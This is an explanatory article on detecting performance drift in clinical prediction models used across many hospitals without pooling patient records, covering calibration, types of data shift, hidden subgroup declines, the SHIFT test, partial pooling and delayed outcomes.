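# Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models Used at Many Sites Without Pooling Their Data

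## One model, many sites, and data that stay where they are

A predictive model in medicine uses a patient's existing hospital records, such as age, blood results or an X-ray image, to estimate the chance that the patient will, say, deteriorate in the next day or return within a month of going home. Staff compare this estimate with a threshold and act on it. Neighbouring hospitals often run the same model because they buy it from the same company. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report that 71% of the US hospitals surveyed used predictive AI inside their electronic health records in 2024. Of these hospitals, 80% had models from the company that supplied their record system, and 79% evaluated or monitored models after installing them, though only 58% did so for all or most of their models.

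Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check a model's accuracy themselves. They also have the fewest patients, which makes a decline harder to notice. Hospitals that use the same model would together see enough cases to notice a decline sooner if they could pool their patients' records. They usually cannot, so they have to work from summaries that each hospital computes from its own records.

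### What it means for a model to work

Suppose that 100 patients in 1,000 have a disease. Sensitivity is the share of those 100 whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of the other 900 whom it does not flag. At a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the model flags 80 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. If sensitivity falls, the model misses more sick patients. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review for the UK medicines regulator, that a fall in specificity means more needless tests, anxiety and avoidable treatment. Both figures depend on the threshold, and lowering it flags more of the sick patients but also more of the healthy ones.

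The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the c-statistic) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would have an AUC of 1. The AUC measures only ranking, so halving every patient's risk score does not change it.

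Checking calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and observed outcomes, can reveal that fault. Among patients given a 10% risk, about one in ten should have the event. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of doctors who offer a biopsy once the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, they will perform many unnecessary biopsies, even if it ranks the men well by risk.

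In practice, a model's calibration can worsen while its discrimination barely changes. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models or their thresholds. One of them predicted transfer to intensive care. Its AUC went from 0.82 before deployment to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration slope, which should be 1 and drops below 1 when risk estimates are too extreme, went from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. Monitoring only the AUC would have shown almost no change in the first six months. Calibration does not always worsen first, however. In a system that worked from scans, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 while the slope fell only to 0.89.

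### How an unchanged model declines

A trained model is a fixed formula that encodes how inputs and outcomes were related in its training data, but hospitals keep changing after the model is built. The model estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome Y given the inputs X. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies the possible changes by which part of the relationship between X and Y they affect.

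The distribution of the inputs, P(X), may change while their relationship to the outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. This is usually called covariate shift. In breast screening, for example, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer* that an AI system's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for more tests, roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment. The upgrade had changed the images, and the AI system needed a different threshold for each version of the X-ray software.

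*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London. The team had set the system's threshold on data from 2016. In 2023 its recall rates at the two services were 11.3% and 12.3%, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system ran silently, so its output did not affect any woman's care. After about two weeks the team reset the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier data.

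A second possibility is that the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. Statisticians call this label shift, meaning that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* describes a model that ranked patients fairly well on new data but gave probabilities that were consistently too high or too low, because dengue was more or less common in those data than in the training data.

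If the new frequency of the disease is known, the model's scores are easy to correct. Guan and colleagues imagine a model moving from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis before anyone examines the patient rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and by Bayes' theorem every patient's odds rise by the same factor. A score of 30% should therefore become about 49%. The frequency of dengue changes with the seasons, and the attempt to estimate it from the new patients without their diagnoses failed.

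Label shift also changes the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are sick. In the example of 1,000 patients, 80 of the 170 flagged are sick, or 47%. If the disease becomes half as common while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model flags 40 sick patients and 95 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value drops to 30%. Doctors would find the model less useful, although it separates the sick from the healthy just as well as before.

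The most damaging shift is concept shift, a change in P(Y|X) itself, in which the same inputs come to mean a different risk. The classic example is EuroSCORE, a formula for the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, at the start of the period, 4.1% of patients died and EuroSCORE's average estimate was 5.6%. By 2011 deaths had fallen to 2.8%, but the average estimate had risen to 7.6%. The estimates rose because patients had become older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* attributes the formula's ageing to rapid improvement in patients' outcomes. EuroSCORE's average estimate went from about a third too high to nearly three times the actual death rate, yet its AUC showed no systematic decline.

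Real cases seldom fit one definition exactly. After the mammography upgrade, for example, the same pixel values no longer represented the same tissue, so the relationship between inputs and outcome had also changed slightly. Rotalinti and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine how much of a decline each kind of change has caused. A model can also appear less accurate when its warnings work, because if doctors treat a patient in time to prevent the predicted event, the prediction counts as wrong.

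### Alarms, chance and delay

Monitoring a model means comparing its recent results with a reference, which is either past data or a level of performance agreed in advance. Results vary by chance even when nothing is wrong, so some alarms will be false. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. A hospital that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will do so in about one test in twenty on a sound model. With monthly tests, that is a false alarm about every 20 months at one hospital, or every two months across ten such hospitals, and staff may soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

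A stricter limit produces fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay, which is the time or number of cases between the start of a decline and the alarm. Much of that delay can come from waiting for outcomes. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the wait ranged from about a day for a transfer to intensive care to as much as eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. The delay is longer when outcomes are rare. The London screening trial included 9,266 women, of whom 73 had a cancer that screening detected, so any estimate of sensitivity was based on 73 people. The recall rate is calculated from every woman screened and needs no diagnosis, so the team could act on it within two weeks. But Kelly and colleagues saw marked swings from week to week and warn that these make drift hard to detect.

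### Why the records stay, and what leaves instead

A log of a model's predictions is itself a medical record. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose a standard log entry for every use of a medical model. These entries may contain patient identifiers, clinical details and evidence of what the doctor did next, so they call for the safeguards that apply to personal health records, including those of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR puts health data in a special category. These rules do not ban sharing outright, and Noori and colleagues expect that hospitals could combine de-identified records where regulations permit, with technical protections.

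The logs also raise ownership concerns. A hospital may not want outsiders to read how its clinicians responded to each alert, and the company behind the model worries that detailed logs can help an attacker copy the model. Under the proposal, health systems can keep the full logs under local control and use only aggregated analyses for wider surveillance.

Moving and storing so much data also costs money. At one New York health system, a single model, which predicts whether patients will miss appointments, generated 2,914,264 log entries in eight months. Noori and colleagues estimate the volume for a whole hospital at gigabytes to terabytes a day.

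The alternative is to send the computation to the data. Each site, meaning an organisation that uses the model, runs it on its own patients and matches each prediction with the outcome once it is known. A program at the site then counts the flagged patients who had the disease and those who did not, and does the same for the patients the model did not flag. It may count separately for each subgroup, such as an age band or a type of scanner. These counts, perhaps with a histogram of risk scores or the result of a statistical test, form the site summary, and only this summary leaves the site.

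Each site sends its summary to a coordinator, which might be the company that makes the model, a public agency or an office that the hospitals run jointly. The coordinator compares each summary with the reference and combines the evidence from all sites. If the result crosses a limit, the site may look for a fault in its data or reset the threshold, the coordinator may warn the other sites, and whoever has the authority may restrict the model or switch it off.

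This way of measuring a model is called federated evaluation. For measures based on simple counts, it gives the same results as pooling the records. For example, the coordinator can add up the sites' flagged and missed cases to calculate overall sensitivity. But when a figure seems odd, the coordinator cannot examine the records itself and has to ask the sites to run another breakdown. Totals can also hide a decline in performance for one subgroup, and very small counts can reveal facts about individuals unless the sites add further privacy protection.

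### A change of test kit at Clalit

The significance of an alarm depends on its cause. Data drift is a change in a model's inputs or outputs, while performance drift is a lasting decline in how well the model does its task. Noori and colleagues describe a case from Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, in which data drift occurred with little sign of performance drift.

Clalit uses a model to estimate which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital admission within a year, and nurses follow up patients in order of risk. One of the model's 48 inputs is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in blood. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from 2018 and early 2019, and after deployment it monitored the distribution of each input. In mid-2023 the monitoring system flagged a shift in LDH. Investigators traced it to a new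 LDH testing kit, which Clalit had adopted centrally in March of that year. The distribution kept shifting for more than another year, presumably because a patient's latest value changes only when the patient has a new test.

To see whether this mattered, the investigators ran the model retrospectively every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, once with the shifted LDH values and once with corrected ones. By 18 months after the switch, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score that was off by more than 0.1% in absolute terms, and about 1% would have had a score off by more than 1%. For most patients, the new kit made almost no difference. Noori and colleagues are more worried, concluding that small shifts in an input can grow into clinically meaningful errors, and they are right that a more influential input could have done more harm. But they report no loss of accuracy,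 and their figures show how far the scores moved rather than how often they were wrong.

The mammography upgrade was also a routine equipment change, and it tripled the recall rate. An observer can't tell from the size of an input shift which of the two cases is at hand. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 sources, calls the relation between such indirect signals and actual performance "highly unpredictable". Clalit still had good reason to watch the inputs. Its model predicts admissions over the following year, so a full check against outcomes for patients scored just after the switch could not have finished before the spring of 2024. The input monitor flagged the shift in mid-2023, and rerunning the model with corrected values required no outcomes.

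## How differences between sites hide a failing subgroup

The new test kit at Clalit barely changed most patients' risk scores but changed a few more substantially. Changes often affect patients unevenly in this way. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* uses the term "fairness drift" for performance drift that differs between patient groups. A hospital that watches only its overall figures can miss a decline in one group, and combining the figures of many hospitals does not always reveal it.

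### Ten hospitals and one subgroup

Suppose ten hospitals use the same model. Each month, every hospital has 100 patients who turn out to have the disease, and the model flags 90 of them, a sensitivity of 0.90. At each hospital, 10 of the 100 are over 80. The model's sensitivity for this subgroup then falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and stays the same for everyone else. Across the ten hospitals, the model now misses 30 patients over 80 each month, up from 10.

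Whether anyone notices the fall depends on its size relative to chance variation. The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error, which for a proportion p among n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 cases at a sensitivity of 0.90, it is 0.03. The last column of the table shows the strength of one month's signal, which is the fall divided by the standard error.

| Patients counted | Positive cases a month | Expected misses, before and after | Fall in sensitivity | Standard error | Signal |
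|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, everyone | 100 | 10 and 12 | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.7 |
| Network, everyone | 1,000 | 100 and 120 | 0.02 | 0.0095 | 2.1 |
| One site, subgroup | 10 | 1 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 2.1 |
| Network, subgroup | 100 | 10 and 30 | 0.20 | 0.030 | 6.7 |

A single hospital that looks at its whole caseload sees two extra misses, which is well within normal variation. Adding up results from ten sites gives ten times as many cases, which strengthens the signal by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Separating out the subgroup strengthens it by the same factor, because the fall becomes ten times as large but only a tenth of the cases remain. A coordinator that does both gets a signal ten times as strong as the single hospital's. The number of months before an alarm depends on the control chart.

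A signal of 2.1 standard errors is weaker evidence from ten patients than from 1,000, because the standard error is a poor guide to how rare a result is when there are only ten cases. A sound model would miss 120 or more of 1,000 patients in about 2% of months, but three or more of ten patients in about 7%. If ten sites with sound models each monitored their own subgroup of ten patients, at least one would see three or more misses in about half of all months.

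Readers have misinterpreted hospital statistics based on small numbers before. In *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) re-analysed mortality ratios for 152 English hospital trusts after a newspaper had named the hospitals with the highest and lowest mortality. The ratios varied more among small trusts than among large ones, a pattern that chance alone would produce.

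The subgroup in the example is spread evenly across sites, which makes its decline hard to see from any one of them. If one hospital treated all 100 of these patients and no others, its overall sensitivity would drop to 0.70, with a signal of 6.7, and its staff would probably notice within the month. Differences between sites also make the decline harder to see. If sensitivity normally ranges from 0.85 to 0.95 at sites where the model works well, because their patients and equipment differ, a site that has fallen from 0.90 to 0.88 is still within the normal range. Comparing each site with its own past results removes this problem but doesn't reduce chance variation.

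### Totals that stay level or rise

So far the decline has been small compared with the noise, and more data would eventually expose it. But a total can also stay level indefinitely. Suppose the model gets better for everyone outside the subgroup, perhaps because new scanners suit most patients, and sensitivity for these 900 patients rises from 0.90 to 0.922. The model then misses 70 of them a month instead of 90. The 20 additional cases detected offset the 20 lost in the subgroup, so the network's sensitivity remains exactly 0.90, and the coordinator can't detect the subgroup's decline by collecting more months of totals.

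Combined sensitivity can even rise while sensitivity falls at every hospital. For example, two other hospitals might have equal numbers of positive cases and sensitivities of 0.95 and 0.80, which average 0.875. Their sensitivities then fall to 0.93 and 0.78, while the first hospital grows until it supplies 75% of the positive cases. The combined sensitivity is now 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.78 = 0.8925, an apparent improvement of 0.0175. The decline within the hospitals lowered it by 0.02, but the shift of cases towards the better hospital raised it by 0.0375. If the coordinator had kept the original equal weights, it would have calculated 0.855 and seen the decline.

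Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) quotes a definition by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality, which for the two hospitals comes to three inequalities:

- P(flagged | after) > P(flagged | before)
- P(flagged | after, first hospital) < P(flagged | before, first hospital)
- P(flagged | after, second hospital) < P(flagged | before, second hospital)

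All three can be true at once because the first also depends on how many patients each hospital contributes. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an older medical example from Colin Blyth, in which a new treatment looked worse overall than the standard one because doctors had given it mostly to local patients, who were much less likely to recover with either treatment.

Changes in where patients are treated can also hide a decline within a subgroup. If a larger share of patients over 80 goes to a hospital where the model works well for them, the model's combined sensitivity for that age group can rise even while it falls at every site. The coordinator therefore needs each site's counts for each subgroup, so it can compare them with that site's reference before combining sites.

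In practice, model performance does decline unevenly across patient groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. They also tested a second version of each model, which they updated whenever its calibration worsened in the population as a whole. The pneumonia model's four updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

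Men had 91% of the operations, so the overall figures mostly described men. The original pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women but worsened for men, which narrowed the gap between them. Anyone tracking only the gap would have seen this as progress. Updating the model then helped men more than women, and in later years the calibration gap was wider than it would have been without the updates. The readmission model drifted overall, but its differences between Black and White patients stayed stable. The study was exploratory and did not correct for its many comparisons. It still gives good reason to track each group's performance separately, because neither the population average nor the gap between groups was a reliable substitute.

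### Groups fixed in advance

The simplest safeguard is a list of exactly defined subgroups that all sites agree on before monitoring starts. If one hospital's oldest age band starts at 75 and another's at 80, or one records age at admission and another at discharge, their counts do not describe the same group. The sites also need a reference for each group, and the model's maker may not have supplied one. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of medical AI devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 19% came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity.

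Some groups are too small to compare by quarter, even in a national system. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because the other groups were too small when the data were divided by quarter. Native American and Alaska Native patients had 11,396 operations from 2014 to 2023, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall pneumonia rate of 2.3%, that is about seven cases a quarter.

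Harm can also fall on people who share a combination of features, such as older women from one ethnic group, and these groups shrink quickly as features are added. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew an evaluation set of 5,000 patients from records of people with diabetes at 130 US hospitals. It included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Analysts often drop such small groups or merge them into an "other" category, which can hide a decline in the model's performance for one of them.

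In the invented network, splitting the patients over 80 into four equal groups leaves each group with 25 positive cases a month across the network, or two or three per site. If sensitivity fell by 0.20 in one group, the network's signal for that group would be 3.3 in a month, compared with 1.1 at a single site. The network can therefore monitor groups that are too small for any site to monitor alone. Each additional group also adds another chance of a false alarm, which the coordinator has to correct for.

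Finding no differences between such small groups is weak evidence that none exist. Herlihy and colleagues tested whether the false negative rate (1 minus sensitivity) varied between their 32 groups and detected no variation. They attribute this to wide confidence intervals and warn against reading it as proof of equal performance.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

A fixed list of groups covers only the harms that someone thought of. In chest X-rays, differences between men and women often reflect something else, such as how many patients have tubes and lines in the picture. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) define the search for a failing group as an optimisation problem, which they treat as open. The goal is to find, among all groups G with at least r members, the one with the largest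 fall in performance, M₀(G) − M₁(G), where M₀ and M₁ are performance before and after. Among thousands of possible groups, some will appear to have large falls by chance, so researchers have to find the group in one set of patients and measure its fall in another.

Bissoto and colleagues did this for a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using a public collection of 223,228 images. They described each image by the model's score and by the features that a general-purpose image model extracted from it. A clustering algorithm then sorted similar images into 15 groups. The team fitted the groups on one set of images and measured performance on 22,281 others.

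Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across these discovered groups, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, age or type of view. Part of this contrast arises because the clustering used the model's scores. One group consisted mainly of images with high scores, so the model flagged nearly all the patients in it, sick or healthy. Other groups are more informative. In one that contained mostly men with a high body mass index, sensitivity was 0.10, compared with 0.47 in the whole test set. Another contained many patients with pacemakers, which the model may have learned to associate with an enlarged heart.

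The recorded data did not explain several groups, although the collection is unusually well annotated. One of these groups had a sensitivity of 0.22. Two others both had many support devices in their images, but their sensitivities differed by 24 percentage points. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists examine the images in such groups and that, if they find no common feature, hospitals still send these patients for manual review. In a network, the sites would have to do this work.

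The study compared groups at one point in time and did not track a decline. But its method would suit a network fairly well, because it needs no diagnoses to assign an image to a group. A coordinator could fit the groups on reference images and send the fitted rule to every site, and the sites would return counts for each group. It may also be possible to find the groups without collecting data centrally. *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning of Latent Patient Representations from Multi-Institutional EHRs* (2026) describes an attempt with 7,057 stroke patients at four hospitals. The combined estimate of the patient types was closer to the result from pooled records than any single hospital's estimate. But all four hospitals belong to one health system, and the method grouped patients by their medical histories, without regard to any model's errors.

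### SHIFT: testing for a group that has declined

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method designed specifically for declines in performance. It compares two datasets, which may come from two hospitals or from two periods at the same hospital. The first stage tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered an unacceptable decline. If so, the second stage looks for variables that could explain it.

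The user first sets two numbers: ε, the smallest share of patients that counts as a subgroup, and τ, the largest decline that is tolerable. For a patient with features x, let Z₀(x) be the model's expected error in the old data and Z₁(x) its expected error in the new data. If the model flags patients of a certain kind, and the share of them who are sick drops from 70% to 50%, their expected error rises from 0.30 to 0.50. The change in average error splits into two parts:

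E₁[error] − E₀[error] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new patients. The first part is the effect of covariate shift, where the hospital now sees more of the patients on whom the model always did badly. The second part is the effect of concept shift, described in the previous section, which the team calls outcome shift. SHIFT makes the same split within subgroups and tests each part separately. The null hypothesis is that performance has not declined by more than τ in any subgroup larger than ε.

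There are infinitely many possible subgroups, so SHIFT does not test them all. It divides the data into two portions and uses one to train machine-learning models of Z₀ and Z₁. For outcome shift, the candidate subgroup is every patient whose estimated Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) exceeds τ. Covariate shift has no such direct rule, so the method searches a grid of possible rules. It also needs the density ratio, which measures how much more common each kind of patient is in the new data than in the old.

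SHIFT uses the second portion of the data to test that one candidate group. Errors in the fitted models would bias a simple comparison, so the method adds a correction term that removes most of this bias, then calculates a p-value by repeatedly reweighting the patients at random. Testing a single group on fresh data limits false alarms, but SHIFT can miss a real decline if it selected the wrong group from the first portion.

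SHIFT's second stage tests the null hypothesis that a change in one variable, or a small set of variables, explains the subgroup's decline. If the test fails to reject this hypothesis, SHIFT flags the variable or set. A flag therefore means only that the explanation remains possible. With little data, the test also fails to reject many wrong explanations, so a person has to check which flagged explanation is true.

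Singh and colleagues tested the first stage on simulated data with 2,000 records from each period. In one simulation, the relationship between inputs and outcome changed for 7.8% of the population, and overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. SHIFT detected the change in 56% of trials, compared with 26% for KCI and 6% for MMD, two standard tests for differences between datasets. In a second simulation, where the inputs shifted, SHIFT detected the change in 94% of trials, KCI in none and MMD in 46%. SHIFT was less good at identifying the affected group, with an accuracy of 74% in the first simulation and 42% in the second. An alarm from SHIFT is therefore better evidence that some group has declined than that SHIFT has identified the right group.

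In a test on real hospital data, a model that predicted readmission of heart failure patients was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but SHIFT found a subgroup, 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, in which accuracy fell by 15.4%. The leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of earlier emergency department visits. The team found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After the team corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift was no longer significant. Part of the decline had come from this correctable data error, although the two hospitals' patients also differed.

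The other real test concerned public health insurance in the United States. A model trained on census data from Nebraska lost 13.7% of its accuracy in Louisiana, and 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half the people there. Updating the model only for that subgroup, and only with demographic variables, raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining for everyone raised it to 0.730. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage over full retraining is uncertain.

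The affected groups in both real cases were large, and the evidence for small groups comes from simulation. Singh and colleagues recommend setting ε so that the smallest group has at least 100 records. The choice of error measure matters just as much. All their experiments counted every wrong prediction equally, including those for healthy patients. If one in ten of the invented network's patients over 80 has the disease, the fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 reduces accuracy in that group by only 2 percentage points. The insurance study set τ at 5 points and the readmission study at 2, so neither setting would have counted this as an unacceptable decline. A network that cares about missed cases would need an error measure that gives them more weight.

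### Running SHIFT without pooled records

A hospital comparing its own past and present data already has all the records in one place, so it can run SHIFT unchanged, though it may have too few patients. To run SHIFT across several hospitals, the network has to change the steps that use individual records from both datasets. The clearest example is the density ratio, which Singh and colleagues estimate by putting old and new records together and training a classifier to tell them apart.

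The sites could train that classifier and the two error models by federated learning, in which each site improves a shared model on its own records and sends back only the model's parameters. The coordinator would then send every site the same rule for the candidate group. Each site would apply the rule to records held out of training and return the number of patients in the group, their corrected excess error and a measure of its variance, which the coordinator could add up across sites. The second stage is harder because its test for outcome shift averages over all pairs of records, including pairs from different hospitals. The fitted models would also have to account for each patient's site. Otherwise a change in the hospitals' volumes, as in the two-hospital example, would look like a change in the patients.

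Splitting the data by hospital would take fewer resources. Two or three large sites would search their own records and describe the group they find with a simple rule, such as patients over 80 with several emergency visits. The remaining sites would count the model's errors in that group before and after the suspected change. This test is fair because their patients played no part in the search, and it requires only ordinary site summaries. It would miss a decline that does not occur at the sites that ran the search.

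Related methods already work at this scale. SHIFT's arithmetic resembles causal inference, the estimation of what a treatment does, and researchers in that field have combined results from many hospitals without sharing records. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) lists an analysis of the risk of death from COVID-19 across 274 hospitals in four countries. *Federated Causal Inference in Heterogeneous Observational Data* (2021) combines summaries from two medical claims databases, after checking the methods on data that could be pooled. In *Privacy-Preserving, Communication-Efficient, and Target-Flexible Hospital Quality Measurement* (2022), 51 hospitals estimated the effects of treatments for heart attack. The federated method reduced standard errors by a median of 82% compared with using a hospital's own patients alone. Adding up ten equal sites in the invented network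 reduces them by 68%. These studies show that the components are practical, but none looked for a subgroup in which a model had declined, so they leave the combination untested.

### Partial pooling

When a group is too small to measure well, statisticians often borrow information from other groups. The technique is called partial pooling or shrinkage, and it usually relies on a hierarchical model, which treats the groups' true values as scattered around a common mean. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, give the standard formula:

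estimate = γ × (the group's own result) + (1 − γ) × (the common value), with γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true values between groups, and d is the chance variance of the group's own result (its standard error squared). In the simplest version, the common value is the overall mean. A large group has a small d, so γ is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the group's own result. For a small group, γ is close to 0 and the estimate moves most of the way to the mean.

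On average, borrowing information across groups makes estimates more accurate. Herlihy and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from a set of 73,988 hospital admissions whose true results they knew. Three methods that borrow information were substantially more accurate than separate estimates for each group, with the greatest gain for groups of 25 patients or fewer. Their own method also made confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports similar gains in accuracy in research on clinical trial subgroups.

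But the same property is a drawback when the aim is to detect a decline. Suppose that true sensitivities in the invented network normally differ between groups with a standard deviation of 0.03, around a common mean of 0.90. One site observes a sensitivity of 0.70 among its ten patients over 80. Its γ is 0.09, so the estimate is 0.88, which reduces a fall of 20 percentage points to 2. With the network's 100 patients, γ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.80. After ten months at the lower level, with 1,000 patients, the estimate is 0.72. The margin of error also shrinks, but by less than the fall does, so the signal is multiplied by √γ. It drops from 2.1 to 0.6 at the single site and from 6.7 to 4.7 across the network's 100 patients.

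*On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* (Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues, 2014) reports this loss in simulations of hospital quality monitoring. Standard hierarchical models were substantially worse than methods with less shrinkage at identifying hospitals with unusual results, especially small ones. Data on stroke deaths at 90 Swedish centres were consistent with the simulations. Average accuracy does not reveal this weakness, because a method can be nearly right about 31 ordinary groups and badly wrong about the one that has declined. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes a simulation in which heavy shrinkage did well largely because the researchers had set the small groups' true values near the overall mean.

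The accuracy of the estimate depends on which mean it moves towards. If the model has declined for patients over 80 everywhere, a site's estimate for them should move towards the result for patients over 80 at the other nine sites. A site that happened to see 0.90 that month would then get an estimate of 0.72, which is close to the truth. If the fault is local, such as one hospital's new scanner, moving the estimate towards the other sites' results hides the decline again. *Model-based metrics* (2021) adds that partial pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on one another, so the coordinator cannot treat them as independent evidence. It is safer to base alarms on the raw counts and use the pooled estimates only to describe how well the model works in each group.

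### Missing and mismatched group labels

All of this assumes that the sites know who belongs to the subgroup. If age were missing at random for 40% of the patients over 80, the network would still have 60 labelled cases a month, and the signal would fall only from 6.7 to 5.2. The danger is greater when age is missing for the patients on whom the model fails. Emergency patients, for instance, may arrive without full registration and also be the hardest to assess. If age were missing for 20 of the 30 patients whom the model missed, and for none of the 70 whom it flagged, sensitivity among the labelled patients would be 70/80, or 0.875, and the signal would be below 1.

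More data would not correct this. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every answer. They drew samples in which answers users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. As the samples grew, the error in the average rating persisted and the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

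A simple precaution is to report patients without a label as a separate group. Herlihy and colleagues removed records with missing demographic information, which is common practice, whereas Bissoto and colleagues kept missing values as a category called "unknown". In the invented example, the 20 missed patients would appear in that category and lower its sensitivity. A rise in the share of unknown patients at one site is also worth investigating, regardless of the model's performance.

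Even when sites record the same subgroup, they may define it differently. If every site's "over 80" group included as many younger patients as patients who are really over 80, the group's measured sensitivity after the decline would be 0.80 instead of 0.70. The decline would still be detectable, with a signal of 4.7, but the measured drop would be only half the real one. Changing a definition during monitoring causes more confusion, because the new figures no longer describe the same patients as the reference. The emergency visits in the readmission study came from two hospitals whose records the same team could inspect. A coordinator can't inspect the sites' records, so each site summary should state which version of each definition the site used and when it last changed.

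## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

The agreed definitions specify which patients each site counts. Before monitoring starts, the sites also have to choose what to measure in those patients and which past results to compare the measurements with. These choices determine how early an alarm can come, and some make certain failures impossible to detect.

| Measure | When it is available | What it can miss |
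|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors, such as missed cases | Once the outcome is clear, after a day or as much as a year | Patients whom nobody tested; events that treatment prevented |
| Calibration | At the same time as confirmed errors | The same patients and events; poor ranking |
| Model outputs | Immediately | A change in the risk that given inputs carry |
| Model inputs | Immediately | The same change; whether a shift does any harm |
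| Clinicians' agreement with the model | Once a clinician has decided, usually within hours or days | Errors that clinicians share or accept |

Only confirmed errors and calibration measure performance directly. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would be well calibrated overall but useless for deciding whom to treat. Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for data drift and for declining performance. They note that the outcomes needed to test performance often arrive late, are expensive to collect or never arrive.

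### Outcomes that arrive late, or only for some patients

Nobody can fully score a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days have passed. During that wait, the model in the invented network would miss 20 additional patients over 80.

Counting outcomes as they come in would make the model seem to underestimate risk. A patient readmitted on day 3 becomes a positive case on day 3, but a patient who stays well becomes a negative case only on day 30, so the results for recent weeks would consist almost entirely of readmissions. Each site should therefore wait the same length of time for every patient before counting the outcome.

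An earlier outcome can stand in for the one a model predicts. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day 5. A substitute outcome in a drug trial has to meet strict criteria, but they argue that the criteria can be looser for monitoring because a false alarm has less serious consequences. However, this check would miss a rise in third-week deaths caused by worse care after discharge.

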